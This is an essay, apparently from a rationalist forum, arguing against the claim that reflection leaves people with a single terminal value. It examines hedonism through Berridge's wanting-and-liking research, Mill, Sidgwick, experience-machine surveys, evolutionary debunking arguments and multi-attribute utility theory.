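3. Therefore pleasure is what everyone really values.

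Blacktrance proposed testing premise 2 by giving people pleasure and asking whether they liked it more than the other things they did. Someone suggested wireheading people by force and seeing whether they chose to switch it off. Blacktrance replied that this might not settle anything, because people might want to switch off something they liked.

If liking an experience means finding it pleasant, then people like the most pleasant experience best by definition, so premise 2 hardly needs a test. The argument therefore depends on whether premise 1 is true, which is much less obvious.

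The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that wanting and liking can change separately. Rats lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at tastes they dislike, much as human babies do. In 1989 the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding, yet they still licked their lips at sugar. In a 1991 experiment, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat far more, but they showed no more signs of liking the taste of sugar.

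So blacktrance is right that what people pursue is an unreliable guide to what they would enjoy. But the experiments don't show whether what people pursue or what they enjoy is the better guide to what they value. An addict may crave a drug he no longer enjoys, and few people would say he values it. This seems to favour enjoyment as the guide, but another explanation is that he disowns the craving. A parent who wants her child to live, by contrast, would go on endorsing that desire however long she thought about it. Berridge himself distinguishes the cue-driven craving he studies in rats from a considered desire like hers.

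Liking also seems a poor guide to someone's values when something has changed what they like. If a drug made people enjoy sorting buttons more than anything they had ever done, nobody would conclude that they had valued button-sorting all along. Blacktrance would say that they valued the pleasure, but the only evidence for this is that they like sorting buttons now, and the drug would have made them like it whatever they had valued before.

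### A child's life for greater pleasure

A questioner asked blacktrance about a harder case, in which a parent refuses an offer of greater pleasure in exchange for murdering her child. Does it follow that she didn't believe the offer? Blacktrance said no and gave three replies.

One explanation was that she may think no such pleasure exists, because nothing could make up for losing a child, though Blacktrance admitted that this might count as not believing the offer. The explanation is plausible if she is thinking of her grief. But the offer could include a drug that removed the grief and every memory of the child, and most parents would probably find that version worse.

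Blacktrance also distinguished the preferences that guide a person's actions from those that govern her enjoyment. Most people would refuse wireheading even if it were free, but would like it once they had it. Likewise, the parent's preference that her child live guides her actions, whatever she would enjoy. Here Blacktrance assumes premise 1, granting that the parent would rather her child lived but not counting that preference among her values.

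The most interesting reply compares the parent to someone facing Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, the chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would leave the second box behind. People who take only the closed box usually end up richer, even though taking both would always add a thousand dollars to whatever is already there. Blacktrance thinks that parents get joy from their children only if they value them in a way that would make them refuse the offer. This may well be true, but if so, a hedonist has good reason to come to value her child for the child's own sake. Once she does, she has a second terminal value, so the reply explains how having more than one could benefit her.

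### Mill's proof and Sidgwick's appeal to reflection

Mill offered what he called a proof of hedonism in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Leaving out his step from each person's happiness to everybody's, it goes like this:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
2. Everyone desires their own happiness, which for Mill means pleasure and the absence of pain.
3. People desire nothing else for its own sake, except as a part of their happiness.
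4. Therefore happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake.

Mill supported premise 1 by saying that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "visible" means "able to be seen", whereas "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. Mill's defenders answer that he was talking about evidence, not definitions, which seems fair.

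Premise 3 is harder to defend. Mill knew that some people want virtue, music or money for its own sake. He said these things begin as means to happiness and later become parts of it. But if happiness is pleasure, virtue can't be a part of it, though the pleasure of being virtuous can. And if happiness is whatever a person wants for its own sake, premise 3 is true by definition and "happiness" is only a name for a collection of values. The commenter who argued with blacktrance had suggested calling such a collection "goodness".

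In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick asks readers to consider knowledge, beauty, freedom and virtue apart from their effect on anybody's consciousness, and expects them to find nothing worth having left. He also claims that people ordinarily praise these things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. His argument does not assume that people desire only pleasure. He admits that some cultivated people seem to disagree with him, and explains this partly by the fact that pursuing knowledge or art for its own sake often brings more pleasure than pursuing pleasure, which gives people a good reason to treat knowledge and art as ends.

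This is the closest thing in philosophy to a careful version of blacktrance's claim, since it relies on what a person would judge after reflecting. But Sidgwick's first question can't produce the answer he needs. Even if nothing has value unless somebody is conscious of it, understanding a proof could still be better than being equally pleased by one that has an error one hasn't noticed, because understanding also requires a mind. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's, made roughly this objection. He held that an awareness of something beautiful can be worth far more than the awareness and the beauty would be separately, and he concluded that several things are good in themselves.

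### Pleasure as the source of other desires

Sidgwick's explanation of why people treat knowledge as an end has a modern counterpart in Matthew Silverstein's "In Defense of Happiness" (2000). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes it, Silverstein's thesis is that the desire for pleasure is at the heart of human motivation and determines how every other desire forms. We can set out the argument for hedonism this way:

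1. People come to want things for their own sake because those things have brought them pleasure.
2. So they would want friendship, knowledge and contact with reality for their own sake even if only pleasure were good.
3. Therefore their wanting these things is no evidence that anything except pleasure is good.

Roger Crisp's "Hedonism Reconsidered" (2006) suggests that people may enjoy their achievements most if they think of them as more than a source of enjoyment.

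Premise 1 is doubtful as a general claim. Berridge's experiments suggest that wanting depends partly on brain systems that don't produce liking, so a desire could presumably form or strengthen without any matching pleasure. Even if every desire began with pleasure, the argument would only remove some evidence for other values. It would not provide evidence that pleasure is good, because people would also want pleasure for its own sake whether or not it was good.

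The argument also does little to reduce the number of things a person values. Even if the chess player came to love the game because she enjoyed her grandfather's praise, she now values chess for its own sake.

Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, gives pleasure an even larger role. On his account, when someone imagines a possible outcome, brain networks that assess value respond with some pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how the person represents the outcome. To desire something is to represent it as pleasant. If Carruthers is right, people can still want things other than pleasure, even though pleasure is involved in every desire. He thinks pleasure carries information about what was good for survival and reproduction, much as a fuel gauge carries information about the tank. A driver who relies on the gauge for every decision about petrol still wants petrol in the tank, and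 would gain nothing by gluing the needle to "full".

### The experience machine

Pleasure usually accompanies the other things people value, so we can rarely tell from ordinary choices whether the pleasure or the other thing matters. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can give a person any experience she likes while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She will think that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse because, he suggested, they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and they want to be a certain sort of person. Somebody who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly. In a 1989 version, Nozick made the choice permanent and had friendly beings from another galaxy provide the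 machines, so that nobody needed to stay outside to help others.

The usual argument against hedonism is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality, even when they ignore their responsibilities to others, and that they prefer it because reality matters to them for its own sake. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) separate the observation from the explanation and reject both.

The main rival explanation for why people refuse the experience machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes a study in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey, and only about 10% accepted a free swap. Someone who refuses the machine may likewise be preferring the life she has simply because she already has it. Weijers therefore reverses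 the story. You learn at a conference that you have been in a machine all along, and you take a pill that shows you reality. It is slightly duller than your life so far, and most of your family either don't exist there or are in machines themselves. You can stay in reality, or take a second pill that returns you to the machine and makes you forget what you learned. In his experience, far more people choose the machine in this version.

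De Brigard (2010) tested reversed stories of this kind in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked students to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave, some for a maximum-security prison and others for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, real or virtual, and that refusing Nozick's machine is therefore no evidence that they value reality. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a further explanation and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

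Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard only reversed the bias, since staying in the machine was the status quo in his stories. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now choose between them for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked which would be best for Boris, ignoring effects on anyone else.

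Rowland then changed the Boris story so that both lives would be equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, ran two new surveys about a machine that serves only one person. Inside it, she would meet improved versions of everyone she loves but no real people. In one survey, her family and friends had already entered their own machines, and she would have no further contact with them whatever she chose.

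| Study | Who answered | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 students | stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 students | Nozick's machine or one's present life | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 82 students | machine or reality for Boris | about 55% |
| Rowland | 81 online workers | machine or an equally happy real life for Boris | 10% |
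| Weijers, 2018 | 140 online workers | one-person machine or reality | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 online workers | the same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were small. When 12 of 24 people choose the machine, the true share could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. People sometimes quote the 13% who left the machine as his overall result, but that figure comes only from the prison version, where hardly anyone would expect most people to choose reality.

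### What status quo bias explains

Status quo bias clearly accounts for some of the refusals. Weijers raised acceptance of the machine from 16% to about 55% in three stages. According to the 2018 slides, removing irrelevant worries about the machine added 16 percentage points, having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last stage directly tests status quo bias, though Weijers thinks that choosing for a stranger also weakens it. The bias may therefore explain somewhat more than half of the shift, and misunderstanding much of the rest. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine had ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break.

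But about 45% still chose reality for Boris, although they knew he would enjoy it much less. If people cared only about pleasure and merely suffered from status quo bias, that figure should have been close to zero. Weijers claims only that the Boris results don't provide strong evidence for or against hedonism. Rowland points out that even those who chose the machine for Boris might value reality, but value a large amount of extra pleasure more. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly argues that people's answers reflect trade-offs, not judgements about what is valuable in itself. On this reading, pluralism is compatible with a majority for the machine, and people who choose reality may still give pleasure a lot of weight.

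Rowland's own study is better suited to testing how many things people value, because its two lives differ in reality but not in happiness. Of the 81 participants, 73 (90%) chose the real life. They could not answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist should, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The encyclopedia also raises what it calls the freebie problem. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so even a committed hedonist should choose the real life in case reality is worth something. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how much people value reality, but it is still some evidence that they value it, since most of the 73 said that it mattered in itself.

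Some of the preference for the status quo that keeps people out of the machine may also not be a bias. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that such a preference is sometimes fully rational, and discusses the view that it is reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist. A man who would not exchange his old friends for slightly more amusing ones is hardly making a mistake. If a similar attachment leads people to refuse the machine, their preference for the status quo explains their refusal only because they value something besides pleasure.

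Weijers's later surveys fit this suggestion. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68% when family and friends were already out of reach, so many people seem to have stayed in reality for the sake of particular people. The machine offered enhanced versions of those same people, whose company would have felt at least as good, so on a hedonist's view no one had anything to lose by entering it.

Guido Löhr's study (2018) found similar answers. Some philosophers refused because they could not ignore a husband and son, or because a girlfriend would be sad. These answers are among the most informative anyone gave about whether people value anything except their own pleasure. The encyclopedia classes them as failures to follow instructions, which they are if the question is what would be best for the chooser.

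Small changes to the thought experiment can greatly change people's answers. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that gave the same pleasure, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%, probably in part because people who take a pill still see the world around them. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being receives constant pure pleasure with no virtual world, and only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, called it a good future that we should aim for. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a LessWrong essay, uses a similar machine against the claim that all human action aims at pleasure. It is a good reply, because somebody who refuses a lifetime of the greatest possible pleasure is not obviously pursuing it, though a few people might refuse only because they dread the operation.

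These surveys record quick answers to strange stories, and a hedonist can say that careful reflection would change those answers. The hedonist may be right, but Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story, and misread it about as often.

### Using evolution to discredit the other values

An evolutionary debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by showing that selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. For example, parents who believed that their own children mattered more than other people's would have left more descendants even if all children mattered equally. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use this kind of argument in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) against partiality towards oneself and one's family. They exempt the principle that everyone's good counts equally,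 because selection is unlikely to have favoured it. A hedonist who uses this kind of argument to show that only pleasure is good has to debunk the other candidates and exempt pleasure.

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, offers a reason for the exemption. His main argument starts from moral disagreement and not from evolution, but he thinks that either would do:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
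2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. Where error is widespread, people should keep only the beliefs that come from reliable processes.
4. The only reliable process that tells us what is good is looking inward at what our experiences are like, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
5. Therefore people should give up all their moral beliefs, except that pleasure is good and whatever follows from that.

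Sinhababu illustrates premise 2 with the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer's audience could take this as part of a happy ending. Premise 3 rests on induction. If other people's moral beliefs are full of errors, one's own probably are too, just as a man who has never seen his own appendix has good reason to think he has one because other people do.

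Premise 4 depends on a comparison with colour. Someone looking at a lemon can focus on her experience of yellow and notice that it is bright. Sinhababu thinks she can likewise focus on a pleasure and notice that it is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something tasty and is convinced again. He attributes some people's judgment that sexual pleasure is bad to guilt or disgust, which are not reliable. He also thinks the belief that pleasure is good survives evolutionary debunking. Creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings, so selection favoured accurate introspection, and the belief came with it as a by-product.

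Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), the best-known debunking argument, also applies to pleasure and pain. Street argues that if pain partly consists in a creature's taking a sensation as something to avoid, its badness depends on the creature's attitude. If pain is instead a bare sensation, selection explains why we judge it to be bad, since animals that didn't mind injuries would have died young. Guy Kahane's "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011) adds that few evaluative beliefs are as easy to explain by selection as the belief that pain is bad. People who use debunking arguments against only the values they dislike are therefore likely to undermine the values they hoped to keep.

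Sinhababu answers that the arguments Street considers do not treat pleasure and displeasure as felt tones of experience. If pleasure and displeasure are felt tones, he argues, we can observe their value directly, so it doesn't matter that selection would also have made us believe in it. Selection would likewise have made us believe in cliffs, which we can also observe directly.

But it is not clear that we do observe the goodness of pleasure. Pleasure feels good in the sense that it is pleasant, but Sinhababu needs it to be good in the sense that the world is better for containing it. Carlsmith calls this sort of case "meta-ethical hedonism" and thinks it is a bad argument. He considers, among other positions, the view that the value of pleasure is something beyond pleasure itself. On that view, a person who looks inward could find the pleasure, but it is hard to see how she could find its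 value. Sinhababu avoids this problem by holding that goodness is pleasure, as water is H2O. He concedes, however, that a person can know that one of two identical things is present without being in a position to know that the other is. Someone could therefore notice her pleasure and still not know that she had found goodness.

Even if the argument works, it does not support blacktrance's claim. Sinhababu wants us to doubt other values but not to reject them, so he would leave us with one value we know about and perhaps others we don't. He also sets aside theories on which two people can have different values without either being wrong. He thinks the argument rules out reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying moral beliefs, because it discredits the judgements people start from. Blacktrance claimed that people would find a single value by working through their conflicting judgements,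 whereas Sinhababu thinks they should discard those judgements and look at their experience. He also expects them to find something different, the goodness of everybody's pleasure, since an experience exactly like one's own must be just as good when someone else has it.

### Whether pleasure is one thing

A commenter on *White Lies* doubted whether the word "pleasure" names a real thing. Saying that people enjoy something because it gives them pleasure, the commenter thought, is like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. The comparison is unfair if pleasure is a recognisable feeling. But a massage, a friend's promotion and a good joke do not feel much alike, and if they have nothing in common, a person who values all three for their pleasantness has not obviously reduced them to one value.

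Nelson (2020) defends the simplest kind of hedonism, on which all pleasures feel fundamentally alike, as do all pains. Sinhababu agrees about pleasures. He thinks pleasant experiences all share feeling good, in the same way that the very different experiences of looking at a lemon and looking at a sunny sky share brightness. The philosopher Fred Feldman finds no such shared feeling and takes pleasure to be an attitude. For example, a man can be pleased that the war is over without having any special sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes phenomenal from attitudinal pleasure and notes that someone could doubt that one kind exists while accepting the other.

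Many philosophers have proposed that a pleasure is an experience that the person having it wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people often take pleasure in finishing a tedious job without wanting the experience to go on. The proposal would also be awkward for blacktrance, who said that wants matter only as a sign of likes. If liking is a kind of wanting, the liking test favours one sort of want over another, and blacktrance would need to give a reason for that.

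Sinhababu has a fallback for people who think pleasures feel good in fundamentally different ways. On this view, which he calls a pluralist variety of hedonism, each basic kind of pleasure has its own kind of goodness. This saves hedonism but not the claim that reflection leaves only one terminal value.

Mill faced a version of the same problem because he held that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, and that people who know both kinds would not give up the higher for any amount of the lower. He thought it better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig. Suppose a woman prefers an hour with a difficult poem to any number of hours in a warm bath. If the poem is better because it is far more pleasant, then the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity. If it is less pleasant and still better, something besides its pleasantness must make it better, perhaps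 the understanding it requires or the beauty of the verse. Sidgwick saw this and thought a consistent hedonist should count only quantity.

Hedonism usually counts both the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain, which raises the question of whether it has one terminal value or two. Pain is more than a lack of pleasure, since a patient under general anaesthetic feels neither and is much better off than one who wakes during the operation. Nelson's theory measures how well a life goes by adding up its pleasure and subtracting its pain, which assumes that both come in the same units. They might, if they are opposite ends of a single scale, like temperatures above and below zero. But a room can't be above and below freezing at once, while a man with a migraine can enjoy a string quartet even as his head hurts. A hedonist can reply that one part of his experience is pleasant and another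 is unpleasant, and that we can still add them up.

To weigh pleasure against pain, we need to know how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. People disagree about this even when they know both feelings well. Some would accept an hour of kidney stones for a week of bliss, and others think nothing could compensate for torture. If we can't find the exchange rate by introspection, a hedonist has to decide how much weight to give each, just as a pluralist does with honesty and kindness.

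## How several values combine in one utility function

Some philosophers think a person can decide how much honesty to give up for more kindness only if both serve some further value, which would then be her only terminal value. Others think she can combine the two directly.

### The demand for an umpire

In *A System of Logic*, Mill argued that there can be only one ultimate standard for judging ends. If there were several, an act might meet one and violate another, and people would need "some more general principle as umpire between them". He used the same argument in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, claiming that where moral rules all have independent authority, arguments about which comes first are little better than sophistry, and people are free to follow their own desires and partialities.

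Mill's "general principle" could be a rule for weighing values, such as "an hour with a friend is worth an hour and a half of study", or it could be a further value that friendship and knowledge both serve. The rule would settle conflicts between friendship and knowledge without appealing to a third value. Mill's argument supports a rule of this kind. To reach a further value, he would have to assume that people can compare two things only by how much of a third thing they contain. Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), calls this assumption "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". When people decide whether to pay more for a handsome bridge, for example, they can weigh beauty against cost without thinking of beauty as a kind of saving.

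Mill thought happiness should control all other ends without being the only one. He argued that people should treat nobility of character as an end that takes priority even over happiness when the two conflict, because the world will be happier if they do. Someone who followed this advice would value both happiness and a noble character for their own sake, and would have a theory about why she should.

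Blacktrance argued instead from the absurd conclusions people can reach when they trade one apparent value for another. For instance, if an hour with a friend is worth an hour and a half of study, then enough study is worth losing the friend. Someone who found this absurd might decide that knowledge had never mattered. But then she would have to accept even stranger trades, such as giving up everything she knew for one more minute of company (unless her knowledge helped her make friends). She would do better to change the rule for trading them, perhaps by limiting how much knowledge can count, so that no amount of it makes up for a lost friend.

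The other commenter's example of bald people and people with hair is also a reply to blacktrance. Even if the people with hair outnumbered the bald people a hundred times in a row, we would have no reason to stop caring about the bald people.

The example shows that a value can be outweighed, even repeatedly, and still count. But blacktrance could say that only one value was involved, since happiness is the same thing whether or not the person has hair. Friendship and knowledge may have much less in common, so we need to know when a person can combine such different values.

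### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences fit a utility function like the one in Yudkowsky's penicillin example, where the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four conditions:

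- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers any chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same.

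If and only if her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever lottery she prefers.

We can find the utilities by asking about gambles. Chris's best outcome at the theatre was tactful honesty, so we give it a utility of 1. His worst was blunt honesty, so we give it 0. We then ask him to imagine a gamble in which he either finds the tactful words or is blunt, and to say what chance of tact would make the gamble exactly as good as a successful lie. If he answers 0.7, the lie has a utility of 0.7. We could equally well use 3 for tact, 2.4 for the lie and 1 for bluntness, because only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.

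None of the four conditions concerns his reasons, so the numbers fit whether he has one value or two. Having a single value doesn't guarantee a utility function either. Someone who cares only about pleasure can violate the independence condition by giving special weight to certainty.

A person can feel torn and still meet all the conditions for having a utility function. She can agonise over whether to miss a friend's birthday for a lecture and still rank her options in a consistent order. She would have no utility function if she preferred the theatre to a lecture, the lecture to a party and the party to the theatre.

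### When the function is a weighted sum

Suppose Hannah values friendship and knowledge, and let f and k stand for how much she has of each. The other commenter suggested that a person could combine her values in a weighted sum, such as

U = 0.6f + 0.4k.

This is the simplest way to combine them, but it doesn't fit everyone's preferences. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu showed when a sum of separate terms, one for each value, can represent preferences between outcomes that involve no chance. If there are three or more values, the main condition is that a person's willingness to exchange some of them doesn't depend on how much she has of the others. Suppose Hannah also values health. She must then be willing to give up the same amount of knowledge for an evening with friends whether she is well or ill. If illness makes company much more precious to her than knowledge, a sum of separate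 terms won't fit. (With only two values, there is no third to hold fixed, so Debreu needed a different condition about how her exchanges fit together.)

Gambles provide a stricter test, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Suppose friendship and knowledge are each measured from 0, for none, to 1, for as much as Hannah could have, and she is offered a choice of two coin tosses. In the both-or-neither toss, heads gives her full friendship and full knowledge, and tails gives her neither. In the one-or-the-other toss, heads gives her full friendship and no knowledge, and tails gives her the reverse. Both tosses give her a 50% chance of each good, so if her utility is a sum of separate terms for friendship and knowledge, she must be indifferent between the tosses.

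She may well not be indifferent. But suppose her attitude to gambles on friendship doesn't depend on how much knowledge she has, and her attitude to gambles on knowledge doesn't depend on how much friendship she has. Keeney and Raiffa show that her utility function then has the form

U = a·u(f) + b·u(k) + (1 − a − b)·u(f)·u(k),

where u(f) and u(k) are her utilities for friendship and knowledge taken separately, each running from 0 to 1. The last term depends on how much she has of both. If a and b add up to 1, this term disappears and the function is a weighted sum. Otherwise we can rewrite the function as a product of one factor for friendship and one for knowledge, so Keeney and Raiffa call it multiplicative.

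| a | b | Last term's weight | Both-or-neither toss | One-or-the-other toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The second row could describe someone who gets little from knowledge without friends to discuss it with, and so would rather gamble on having both. The third row could describe someone for whom either is nearly enough, and who would rather be sure of getting one. For each of the three people, a single utility function combines both values.

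### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

G. E. Moore's "organic unities" are wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. His best-known example is the awareness of something beautiful. Suppose the beautiful object alone is worth 1, consciousness alone is worth 1, and awareness of the object is worth 20. No weighted sum can give these numbers, because 1 and 1 make 2. But if o is 1 when the object exists and c is 1 when someone is conscious, and each is otherwise 0, the following function does, provided that anyone who is conscious when the object exists is looking at it:

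U = o + c + 18·o·c.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that adding more of one good thing can make a life worse if it upsets the balance with the others. A utility function can allow for this too. If U = f + k − 2|f − k|, where f is friendship and k is another good, five units of each are worth 10. A sixth unit of friendship lowers the total to 9, because it adds 1 and the imbalance subtracts 2.

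Such cases may only show that we have described the parts badly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that adding up values rests on separability, which means that swapping one component for another always changes the value of the whole in the same direction. If a swap sometimes makes things better and sometimes worse, he thinks we haven't identified all the relevant components. Kant, for example, thought that happiness was good only for people who deserved it. We can restore separability by treating deserved and undeserved happiness as different components. According to Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, W. D. Ross took a similar approach to Moore's favourite example, the enjoyment of beauty. Ross regarded it as a blend of pleasure and insight, which were both already on his list of goods, so he saw no need to list it separately.

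This is often good advice, but we could make any set of values additive by redescribing the parts. In the extreme case, we could treat each complete outcome as a single component, leaving nothing to add. So how many values someone has, and whether they can be added together, depends partly on how we divide them.

### Harsanyi's theorem applied to one person

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under two assumptions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, apart from a possible constant. The preferences of the group and of every member must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

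We can apply the theorem to one person, Hannah, by treating her values as the group's members and her overall preferences as the group's preferences. One ranking orders lotteries by friendship alone, and another orders them by knowledge alone. If Hannah is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both rankings place them equally, her utility function must be a weighted sum of the utility functions for friendship and knowledge. If she also prefers any lottery that is better for one value and no worse for the other, both weights must be positive. Someone who has stopped valuing knowledge gives it a weight of zero, which violates this last condition but not the others. So the theorem allows people to drop values but gives them no reason to.

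The indifference condition rules out some reasonable preferences. The two coin tosses give Hannah the same chance of friendship and the same chance of knowledge, so they tie in both rankings, and the condition requires her to be indifferent between them. If she prefers the both-or-neither toss because she wants friends to share her knowledge with, she breaks the condition. She could avoid this by counting shared knowledge as a third value with its own ranking, but that is Schwarz's move again, and it brings back the problem of how to count values.

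Unlike values, people also have attitudes to risk. A member of a group can tell us whether she would gamble a small flat for a chance of a large house. To construct the friendship ranking, we instead have to ask Hannah how she would gamble with friendship while her knowledge stayed the same. If her answer depends on how much knowledge she has, there is no single friendship ranking to put into the theorem.

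### Ten hours a week

Suppose Hannah has ten free hours a week to divide between her friends and her books. Each hour with friends produces one unit of friendship, and each hour of study produces one unit of knowledge. If her utility function is 0.6f + 0.4k, an hour with friends is always worth 0.6 and an hour of study is always worth 0.4. She spends all ten hours with her friends, for a total utility of 6, whereas an even split would have given her 5.

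Then she finds a better teacher, and each hour of study produces two units of knowledge. An hour of study is now worth 0.8, so she spends all ten hours studying, for a total of 8, although her values have not changed. With this function, she always spends all her time on one activity, and she switches to studying when an hour of it produces more than 1.5 units.

Most people don't divide their time this way, because the tenth hour of something usually matters less to them than the first. Square roots are a simple way to represent this:

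U = 0.6√f + 0.4√k.

With the original teacher, f + k = 10. Hannah should move time from one activity to the other until the last few minutes of each add the same amount to her utility. The extra utility from a little more f is 0.3/√f, and from a little more k it is 0.2/√k. These are equal when

√f / √k = 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, so f / k = 2.25.

She therefore spends about 6.9 hours with her friends and 3.1 hours studying.

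| Utility function | Knowledge from an hour of study | Hours with friends | Hours of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6f + 0.4k | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6f + 0.4k | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6√f + 0.4√k | 1 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.6√f + 0.4√k | 2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

In the situation of the top row, Hannah gives friendship every hour she has, as would a person who valued nothing else. The better teacher would reveal the difference, because a person who valued only friendship would ignore him. Blacktrance said that when people's values conflict, they should decide what matters more, until they have only one value. But Hannah can decide that an hour with friends matters more than an hour of study, act on that for years, and still value knowledge.

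But the change of teacher wouldn't distinguish Hannah from a hedonist who got 0.6 units of pleasure from each unit of friendship and 0.4 from each unit of knowledge. The hedonist would have the same utility function and would divide her time in the same way. Using square roots wouldn't distinguish them either, since a hedonist can also say that things become less enjoyable as people have more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one of the main ways monists explain why our choices look as if we have several values. As with Chris's honesty, we would need a case that separates the two explanations, so we could ask whether Hannah would still value knowledge that brought nobody any pleasure.

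### Whether a combination is one value

Blacktrance evidently meant more by a single value than a combination of values called "goodness", the name the other commenter suggested. If naming the combination were enough to make it one value, blacktrance's claim would be true of anyone with a utility function, and nobody would have to give anything up to reach a single value.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who holds that well-being is the only value may be a monist in name only, if by "well-being" she means pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. Heathwood suggests a better test, which is to ask what makes each good thing good. Suppose a man who values pleasure and knowledge enjoys his coffee and learns something from the newspaper. In his view, the coffee was good because it was pleasant and reading the paper was good because he learned something, not because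 both are examples of "pleasure or knowledge". He has two explanations, so he has two values. A hedonist would explain both by the pleasure they gave, so she has one. By this test, Hannah's "goodness" isn't one value, since an hour with her friends is good because of the friendship, not because it raises 0.6f + 0.4k.

One could object that a single explanation remains, that Hannah wants these things. Many philosophers and economists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and Heathwood classes this theory as a form of monism. But the theory is about what makes a life go well, and Hannah can accept it without wanting friendship and knowledge for the sake of satisfying her wants. If she valued only getting what she wanted, she would gladly take a pill that made her want only things she already had, such as tap water. Most people would refuse the pill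 because they want their friends, not just to have some want satisfied.

A monist may also object that a list of values is arbitrary unless something explains why those values are on it, and that whatever explains it must be the one real value. Heathwood notes that we can also ask the monist why pleasure is the only item on her list. Evolution and learning probably explain why Hannah cares about friendship and knowledge, but she doesn't value them for the sake of whatever made her care about them.

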